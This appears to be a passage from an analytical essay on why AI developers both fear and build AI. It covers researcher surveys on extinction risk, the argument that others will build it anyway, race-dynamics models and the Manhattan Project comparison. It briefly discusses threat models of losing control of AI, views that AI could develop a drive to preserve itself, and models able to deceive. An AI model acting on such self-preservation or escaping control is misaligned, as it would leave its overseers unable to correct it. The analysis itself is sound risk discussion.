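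Over the same year, the date by which respondents gave these machines a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner without becoming more afraid of it, which suggests that the belief that AI will come soon is partly separate from the belief that its effects will be enormous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether such shifts reflect real progress or an old habit of placing the technology 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2047 forecast was 24 years ahead when the respondents made it.

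Fear of AI also did not always come with a wish to limit it. Grace and colleagues asked what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, if any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Many more, 70%, wanted society to give safety research higher priority. So the third of respondents who combined hope with serious fear did not all hold the dual position, which also includes the view that AI needs limits.

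### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues also asked their respondents more directly about extinction, assigning each person one of three versions of the question at random. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16%. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI. Their median answer was 10% and their mean 19%.

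These answers can't both be right, because extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Respondents were randomly assigned a version, so the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the disaster easier to picture. The survey a year earlier produced almost the same two medians and the same order of means. A third version, which asked only about the next 100 years, had a median of 5%, the same as the version with no time limit.

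Forecasts of dates were even more sensitive to how the question was asked. The typical forecast for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 17 years away when people named the year, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. The forecast was 2047 for automating all tasks and 2116 for automating all occupations, though the two sound much alike. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events. So the difference between 5% and 10% in any of these surveys doesn't mean much.

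A survey by University College London shows how different the answers to two fair questions can be. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and described the results in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

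That headline doesn't follow, because the question asked each person for only one thing. A researcher who thought AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction but was certain to spread false information might name false information. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, far more than the share who gave extinction at least a 10% chance. The London figure is good evidence that extinction isn't at the front of most researchers' minds, but it does little to show that they consider the risk negligible.

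Tech Brew (2025) reported that 51% of respondents in the same survey thought AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, while 24% disagreed. Four in ten said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. The question about inevitability didn't include a date, so people who expected the technology in five years and people who expected it in two hundred could both have agreed.

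### Who didn't answer

The 2023 survey's 15% response rate leaves plenty of room for error. Of those who responded, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If nonrespondents were half as likely to think so, the figure for everyone invited would be 22% (0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 19). Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. There is some reason to suspect this, since respondents who had already thought a good deal about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. If they were also more likely to respond, the averages are too high.

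Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague about the subject, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to open the survey. They also offered everyone $50, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. In the later journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers critics by arguing that misunderstandings have made the method seem weaker than it is.

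The vague invitation is the most convincing of these defences. Similar response rates across groups are less convincing, because two people with the same job in the same country can have different views about extinction.

### Later surveys

Grace's group repeated the survey in 2024 and published the results in 2026. Alexander reports that it covered 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. The comparable share for extinction in 2023 was 41% to 51%, depending on the wording, so concern held steady or rose a little. Most of these researchers had no AI product to promote, which counts against the theory that the warnings are marketing.

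Support for slowing down may have risen more. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 35% preferred slower progress, but the question covered AI in general, and someone might want to slow frontier development while speeding up other AI work.

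None of these surveys links a person's fear to that person's belief in AI's power. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closer. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience and got 111 responses, a rate of 10%. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For this purpose Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for five of the statements:

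| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

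The safety researchers were the most worried group and also the most confident that existing methods would work, as we would expect if belief in AI's power produces fear. Field didn't ask how much good people expected from AI, so the survey can't show whether that belief also produces hope.

The safety group was also small, with ten people at most, and most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to. People apply for such a fellowship because they already think powerful AI is possible and dangerous, so the two beliefs would go together in this group even if they rarely did elsewhere.

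Field found two clusters of opinion across the whole sample. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and they tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could switch them off. They also wanted AGI sooner. Others saw AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI. Beliefs about control separated these two groups at least as clearly as beliefs about power did, which in the model means that the groups differed over p.

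Many respondents didn't fit neatly into either cluster. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the risk is real but gets too much attention.

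Field argues that unfamiliarity explains some of the disagreement. Instrumental convergence is the argument that gaining power helps with almost any goal, and about 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The least worried people knew the least about such ideas. But the causation could run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

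### People inside the companies

Field's industry respondents were, if anything, slightly less worried than the academics. But there were at most 18 of them, and "industry" covers any engineer who works with machine learning, most of whom have never trained a frontier model.

Evidence about frontier developers is less systematic. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" and that its development might outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement expresses both hope and fear, much as the model would predict. But the signatories chose to sign a text that somebody else had written, so we can't tell from their number what share of staff hold either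 view.

Outside experts expect slower progress than company leaders do. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quoted Amodei's prediction that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* polled a panel in April and May 2026 about a similar milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said that if this happens this century, it will happen in 2050. Some of the gap may come from wording, since Grace and colleagues got answers 69 years apart when they asked about occupations instead of tasks. Company leaders may also have good reason to expect faster progress, because they see how quickly each model improves on the last, but they have a financial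 stake in it too.

### LeCun and Ng

If belief in AI's power produces fear, developers who expect less of current methods should be less afraid. Yann LeCun is the best-known example. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he argued that language models lack several things that intelligence requires, including an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as was in the text used to train the largest language models. He concluded that training on text alone would not lead to human-level AI.

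Language models now carry out long programming and research tasks that involve planning, so this part of LeCun's case is weaker than it was. But he also has a separate argument that would apply even to very capable systems.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Fridman's podcast into individual premises. It compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

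LeCun expects gradual progress, with defences improving alongside threats. If someone uses AI to send manipulative messages, for example, he thinks the recipient's own AI assistant will be at least as clever and will block them like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more while rewriting itself. He warns that there might be no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

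In the model's terms, LeCun gives present systems a low M and later ones a high p. His case therefore only partly supports the shared premise, because he would probably stay calm even if he came to expect much more of current methods. Consistent with this, Koçak and colleagues found that the podcast's guests disagreed about existential risk mainly because their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect differed, and rarely because their values or views of the present did. The study covered only the guests' public statements, which may not reflect why they hold their opinions.

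Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu. In 2015 he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might be real one day but was too distant for anyone to do useful work on it. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed with a similar statement.

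Ng's comparison depends almost entirely on the danger being far in the future. It has become harder to defend now that AI writes most of the new code at a frontier developer, though someone can accept that fact and still think that machines with dangerous goals of their own are a long way off.

LeCun and Ng have both spent their careers building AI, and LeCun now runs a company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Neither needed to believe that superintelligence was imminent to find the work worthwhile. Yudkowsky expects far more of AI than either of them does, but he thinks nobody should build superintelligence now.

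## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Belief in AI's power can explain why a person feels both hope and fear, but many people feel both and never go near an AI company. Developers who feel both and build AI anyway usually give one reason: others will build dangerous AI whatever they do, so careful people should be among the builders. This is the argument for taking part. Altman made it in his 2015 email to Musk. In steps, it goes like this:

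1. Other people will build very powerful AI, nearly as soon, whether or not careful people join in.
2. How dangerous that AI is depends on who leads its development.
3. Only companies at or near the front can study the newest systems and influence other developers and governments.
4. Therefore careful people should build AI and try to lead.

The conclusion does not follow from the first three steps alone, because they leave out how much harm a careful company does by adding one more competitor.

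### Whether others would build it

Amodei defends the first premise near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks powerful AI is so simple to make that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that its invention was probably inevitable once people had the transistor. He argues that if one company doesn't build it, others will "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies stopped, he argues, authoritarian governments would keep going, because the technology is so valuable to them and nobody could enforce an agreement to stop.

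The remark about the transistor supports only the weaker claim that somebody would build it eventually. A careful person who could delay powerful AI by ten years would have a good reason to stay out, so the argument depends on others building it "nearly as fast." That is easy to believe of any single company in 2026, because the leading developers are close together and, if one closed, its staff and customers would mostly go to the others. It was less obvious ten years ago. A handful of researchers at OpenAI built the first GPT models when much of the field was working on other things, and it's hard to say how long anyone else would have taken to try the same approach.

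The claim about whole countries is more disputed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, because regulations affect which uses of a technology make money. In the testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, Krueger listed money and "If we don't do it, somebody else will" among the developers' motives. He thinks they are wrong to believe that nobody can stop the race. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of energy, and without them the race could not continue at anything near its current speed.

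Amodei also wants to restrict chips. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian states chips and the equipment for making them, which he thinks would hold those states back for a few years and give democracies time to build AI more carefully. He and Krueger agree that whoever controls the chips can slow AI down, but Krueger would slow everyone down, while Amodei would slow only authoritarian states. The first premise is therefore partly a prediction about what governments will choose to do, and developers who lobby governments can affect whether it comes true.

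In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) proposes testing the prediction. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and plans for the arrival of superintelligence. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland was answering Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Nobody has made China a serious offer like the one Lifland describes, so neither man has direct evidence about how China would respond.

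### Whether it matters who leads

In the same essay, Amodei recalls wondering as early as 2016 whether to work in AI at all. People would ask him whether the benefits were worth the risks, as if the odds were fixed. He came to think that the odds depend on the builders. Whether a terrorist can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on what safeguards the developer adds and how well it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

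These examples show that a careless developer can make AI more dangerous, but not that a careful one can make it safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without giving an argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), rejects the second premise. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it or how careful they were. Amodei and Soares disagree about a technical question, how hard alignment is, and the argument for taking part depends heavily on the answer.

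### What only a leader can do

The third premise has two parts, one about research and one about influence. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for the research part and calls it a major reason the company exists. It says that some of the worst problems may arise only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods, such as having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how well each method works as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody needs to have evidence of the danger.

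This argument has some merit. In September 2026 Amodei compared aligning the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. But a researcher who needs access to a frontier model doesn't necessarily need to build one. Anthropic has since started working with embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors whose access inside the company is similar to that of employees. Somebody still has to build the models they assess, but the need to study new systems is a weaker reason to found a company than it was.

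Amodei calls the influence half of this argument the "race to the top". He says the phrase means getting companies to compete on safety, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

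Influence over law is easier for outsiders to see. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that make AI companies more open about safety. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic of the company, concedes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has "probably" improved some competitors' safety practices. That hedge seems right, since customers, regulators or their own staff may have led rivals to adopt similar practices, and the hiring story comes only from Amodei.

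### When joining lowers the risk

The argument for taking part holds only under a certain condition. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if a careless developer leads, and q the chance if a careful one does. Let s be the chance that joining changes who leads, by putting a careful developer in front where a careless one would have been. Joining then removes s(r − q) of risk. But it also speeds up the race, which leaves everyone less time for safety work. Call the risk this adds a. Joining lowers the total risk only if

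s(r − q) > a

These numbers are purely illustrative:

| Careless leader (r) | Careful leader (q) | Chance of changing the leader (s) | Risk removed | Risk added (a) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.2 | 2 points | 1 point | Falls by 1 point |
| 20% | 10% | 0.2 | 2 points | 3 points | Rises by 1 point |

The rows differ only in a, yet they lead to opposite decisions. Joining is worthwhile in the top row if s is above 0.1, but in the bottom row s has to be above 0.3, which is hard for one company in a crowded field to achieve and even harder for one employee.

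The condition also shows why the argument appeals mostly to people who put the odds of catastrophe somewhere in the middle. A commenter in an online discussion of Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* argued roughly that a company should stop if doom is almost certain, because racing can't lower the risk, and should race if there is no risk. Anywhere in between, the commenter argued, a company that is safer than its rivals may do most good by staying ahead. At both extremes r and q are nearly equal, so a careful leader can do little to lower the risk. Soares thinks both are close to 100%. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that things have roughly even odds of going well even if humanity stays reckless. This would put r near 50%, so a careful developer could lower the risk a lot.

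If the race to the top works, r falls because careless developers become safer too. Suppose no careful company would otherwise have led, and joining brings r down from 20% to 16%. The total risk falls from 20% to 14.8% (0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 10), before adding a. So joining is worthwhile as long as a is below 5.2 points. Four of those points come from the improvement in rivals and only 1.2 from the chance of leading. This version of the argument is stronger, but it gives less support to the conclusion that careful people should *lead*, because who wins matters less as rivals become safer. Amodei notes that the race to the top still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully.

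He also admits that there is "a real tension" in leading, because a leading company does more to raise the others' standards but also speeds up the field. So s and a tend to rise together. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic says it began to deploy Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Waiting kept a low and probably kept s low too, since OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the market. In September 2026, Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race. The company now has far more influence over how AI develops and gives its rivals far more reason to hurry.

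Nobody has measured a for any company. We can't rerun the 2020s without Anthropic to see how fast OpenAI and Google would have gone.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Speeding up is risky because developers respond to one another. People usually describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. In this example, two developers, A and B, can each slow down or race. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

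| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B slows, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing either way, and so does B. Both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied this game to the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The signatories acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

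The result depends on the payoff of 4 for racing while the other developer slows. A developer who takes its own warnings seriously might doubt that winning a reckless race is the best outcome, since a catastrophe would kill the winner along with everyone else. If that payoff is 2.5 instead of 4, A does best by slowing when B slows and by racing when B races. Each developer would then slow down if it were confident that the other would too. That confidence is still hard to achieve, but inspections could provide it. In the original game, each would want to cheat even if it trusted the other completely. A developer that fears AI more therefore has a weaker excuse for claiming that the game forces it to race.

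Karnofsky objects to the prisoner's dilemma for a different reason. According to Wiblin, he strongly rejects the view that everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, some developers would rather have everyone race than have everyone slow down. They would keep racing even if their competitors promised to slow down, and only a government could make them stop. That helps the argument for taking part, because a careful company couldn't end the race by setting a good example. But it also means that "the race forces us to" is a dishonest excuse for some of the companies that use it.

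### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman extended the analysis to any number of teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that this AI is safe. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

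The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping safety work. If μ is 4, a very able team can be completely safe and still beat most rivals. If μ is 1, a team that skips all its safety work can catch up with almost any rival.

The last variable is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI turns out to be safe. At 0, a team is as happy for the rival to win as to win itself, and at 1, it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

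Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level x. To overtake it, the runner-up must choose a safety level below x − Δ, so winning is worth at most x − Δ to the runner-up. Losing is worth x(1 − e), because the leader's AI is safe with probability x and the runner-up values that outcome at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. The runner-up therefore won't try to overtake as long as x(1 − e) is at least x − Δ, that is, as long as x is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1. So the leader's margin limits how safe the first powerful AI is, and the more the teams dislike losing to each other, the larger the margin needed for a given level of safety.

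When the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level, μ/(ne) for n teams, again with a ceiling of 1. At maximum enmity (e = 1), the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill | Teams | No information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (μ = 1) | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| Low (μ = 1) | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| High (μ = 4) | 2 | 0% | 23% |
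| High (μ = 4) | 5 | 20% | 45% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every pair of rows. With five teams instead of two, the leader's margin is usually smaller, and each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that, in their model, the danger rises as teams learn more about capabilities. A team without this information has to give up safety for an uncertain gain. Two teams that can see they are nearly level know that a small cut in safety is enough to take the lead, so they undercut each other until little safety is left. AI developers today publish test scores with every new model, so they are much closer to full information than to none. The model only covers openness about capability, so openness about safety may work differently.

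Enmity is the part of the model that is hardest to reconcile with the argument for joining the race. The argument's second premise is that it would be dangerous for the wrong company to win, and a team that believes this has high enmity. In the model, that belief makes the first AI less safe whether or not the belief is true. With a lead of 0.25, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the winner's safety level from 0.25 to 0.5. Distrust of an existing developer helped to create both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each probably added enmity to the race as well as another competitor.

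But all the teams in the model have the same preferences and would give up the same amount of safety in the same position, so none is more careful than the others. The argument for taking part assumes that some developers would refuse to cut corners that others would cut. *Racing to the Precipice* therefore gives good reason to think that a is above zero, but it can't show whether s(r − q) is larger than a.

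### Alexander's defence and the replies

Scott Alexander, who doesn't build AI, gives the fullest recent defence of the argument in *Against SURA* (2026). His Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades. His Plan C is for a world that fails to agree on a pause. Under Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can, then stop together just before superintelligence. A six-month lead would give them six months to do alignment research with the help of the most advanced AI anyone has had. They would release their system just before less careful rivals catch up.

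Alexander prefers Plan A and calls Plan C dangerous. He argues against a view he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), under which careful companies should stop and their worried employees should quit, whatever anyone else does. He thinks this would give up the backup plan while doing little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He grants that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the futures in which humanity survives involve something like Plan C, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects that reasonable calls to stop will help both plans. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that a company can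 be the best of the available choices and still not be good enough, which in the formula means that q can be lower than r and still be far too high.

An older objection is that careful companies add to the race. When Anthropic published its core views in 2023, a reader in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* accepted that the company needed money and deals with large technology firms, but thought the result was "an accelerated race". The reader put the chance of the most pessimistic scenario at about a third, which seemed too high for anyone to be speeding towards it. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy despite many mistakes. Those sacrifices are some evidence for his view, but he is judging his own company, and its record can't show what would have happened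 without it.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a more general problem. He compares Plan C with the open nationalism of an American technology entrepreneur who wants the United States to dominate AI. He thinks the two amount to the same plan, though they sound very different. In both, the reasoning is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should get there before the bad guys do. He borrows a test from Alexander's own earlier writing, that a good weapon, such as logical debate, works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing fails this test because it works equally well for both. If everyone who believes they are the good side decides to race, the race speeds up without the good side becoming more likely to win.

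The emails of OpenAI's founders suggest how easily this happens, since nobody in them thought of himself as the careless one. Even modest self-flattery can reverse the argument's conclusion. Suppose a company thinks its leadership would reduce the risk from 20% to 10%, but the true figure is 18%. With s at 0.2, joining reduces the risk by 0.4 percentage points instead of 2, so joining is a mistake even at the smaller of the two costs in the table, 1 point.

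*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's answer. Alexander says he favours bargains that benefit everyone, so his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one. This answers the charge that he wants to race for its own sake. But it gives an outsider no way to identify the careful companies, and Buterin's objection applies to anyone who picks their own.

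Plan C also depends on the developer having a lead it can use up. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be under a month. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that a small lead adds little safety. If alignment needs many years of work, as Lifland believes, even a six-month lead would be far too short.

Geoffrey Irving (2026), an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander has attacked a weak version of stopping. In the version Irving describes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, one frontier developer announces that it has stopped training more capable models, on terms it defines, and moves the staff to alignment and product work. If no one else pauses, it starts training again. The company would risk part of its lead but not its existence. It would also find out whether its competitors would carry on, as the argument for taking part usually assumes they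 would.

Irving doubts that it would be easier for a company to promise to pause if its rivals pause. To keep that promise, the company would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether its rivals had really paused, and he says companies don't tend to act on that sort of evidence.

### The atomic bomb

In March 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* why private companies should build something Anthropic has compared to nuclear weapons, when American law doesn't let companies build those. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons, and that society has to decide which products may leave it. AI does differ from the atomic bomb in having possible benefits such as a cure for cancer. But the bomb is still the best historical test of the argument for taking part, because the scientists who built it gave nearly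 the same reason, which later stopped applying.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project were refugees from Hitler, and for them the prospect of a German bomb justified the work. But by 1942 the German army had given up hope of having a bomb in time for the war, and in late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were not close to building one.

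Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, only because he feared Germany would build one. When he heard in late 1944 that the Germans had dropped their project, he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve. Historians usually count him as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", he gave his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use the weapon.

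Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later testified that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the use of the bomb.

Some scientists elsewhere in the project did try to limit what they had built. In June seven of them at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report. The Franck Report predicted a nuclear arms race if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, and proposed first demonstrating it to the world in a desert or on a barren island. Within days a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them. They pointed out that Germany's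 defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on the United States. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

This case counts against the third premise. Szilard and Franck were insiders with rare knowledge of the weapon, but this got them a hearing at most. Once the bomb was nearly ready, the decision about its use belonged to the government and the army. Scientists had more success after the war, when they helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control. AI developers have more power than Szilard did because they own what they build, but they could lose some of that power if governments came to see AI mainly as a weapon.

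The project, which began as a race against a competitor that wasn't seriously trying to build a bomb, also helped another rival build one sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed its designs to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

At a government hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer explained why he had dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb after physicists found a workable design. He said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He said the same had been true of the atomic bomb. This fits Rotblat's account of his colleagues and suggests that fear of a rival may bring people into a project even if something else keeps them there.

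The comparison is unfair to AI developers in one respect. Their competitors release new models every few months, so the developers' first premise rests on far better evidence than the fear of a German bomb did. The scientists of 1945 also still had a war with Japan to end.

The Los Alamos scientists' case is more worrying when we ask whether people stop when their reasons change. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In 2023 Anthropic said that in such a case its role would be to gather the evidence, sound the alarm and help prevent the development of dangerous AI, though it warned that the signs might be "sudden and hard to spot". At Los Alamos the signs were about as clear as they could be, first the captured papers and then Germany's surrender, but almost everyone kept working.

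## Silicon Valley's norms about technology

Critics of AI companies often attribute developers' support for both building and limiting AI to Silicon Valley's culture. They argue that developers who fear AI keep building it because the people around them don't treat stopping as a serious option. That culture can't explain every case of people building a technology they fear, since the scientists at Los Alamos kept working on the atomic bomb long before anyone used the name Silicon Valley.

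The main norm is an unwritten expectation that someone who sees a problem should build something to fix it. Andreessen takes this furthest, writing that there is no material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology", that more technology cannot solve. He lists vaccines for pandemics and the Green Revolution for starvation. The words "or by technology" matter most for AI, because someone who believes the remedy for a dangerous machine is a better machine can become very frightened of AI without ever asking whether to stop making it. Altman and Musk responded to their worries about DeepMind in 2015 by planning another AI laboratory.

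Programmers have older habits with the same effect. In a 1984 book, the journalist Steven Levy listed six values that he called the hacker ethic ("hacker" meant a devoted programmer). They included mistrusting authority and judging people by their programs rather than their age, degrees or position. Fred Turner's *How Digital Technology Found Utopian Ideology* retells Levy's story of David Silver, a 14-year-old who hung around the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Silver got a robot insect to do things that the graduate students were still theorising about. People who admire that story are unlikely to take their worries to a regulator first, or to listen for long to critics who have built nothing.

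### The Californian Ideology and the Hackers' Conference

The best-known account of these norms, *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995), tries to explain how hippies and free-market conservatives came to share a faith in computers. The two sides had clashed in May 1969, when Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against protesters in a Berkeley park and one man died. By the 1990s, radicals from the protesters' side expected computer networks to create an "electronic agora", a public square without censors or bosses. Conservatives expected the same networks to create a nearly perfect market with very little government. *The Californian Ideology* argues that both sides believed in technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Since they expected computers to bring freedom anyway, they didn't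 have to agree on what kind.

They thought this belief suited programmers and engineers, who were well paid and fairly independent but had no guarantee of their next contract. They also thought it was historically wrong, because American taxpayers had paid for most of the internet's first twenty years and Californian companies had depended for decades on government orders for planes and missiles.

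In an interview in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), Barbrook said he and Cameron had been too busy setting up a master's course to do research in the Bay Area. They worked from books, magazines and whatever they could find online, and their main target was *Wired* magazine. Their work is good evidence of what *Wired* printed, but it doesn't show how many engineers believed it.

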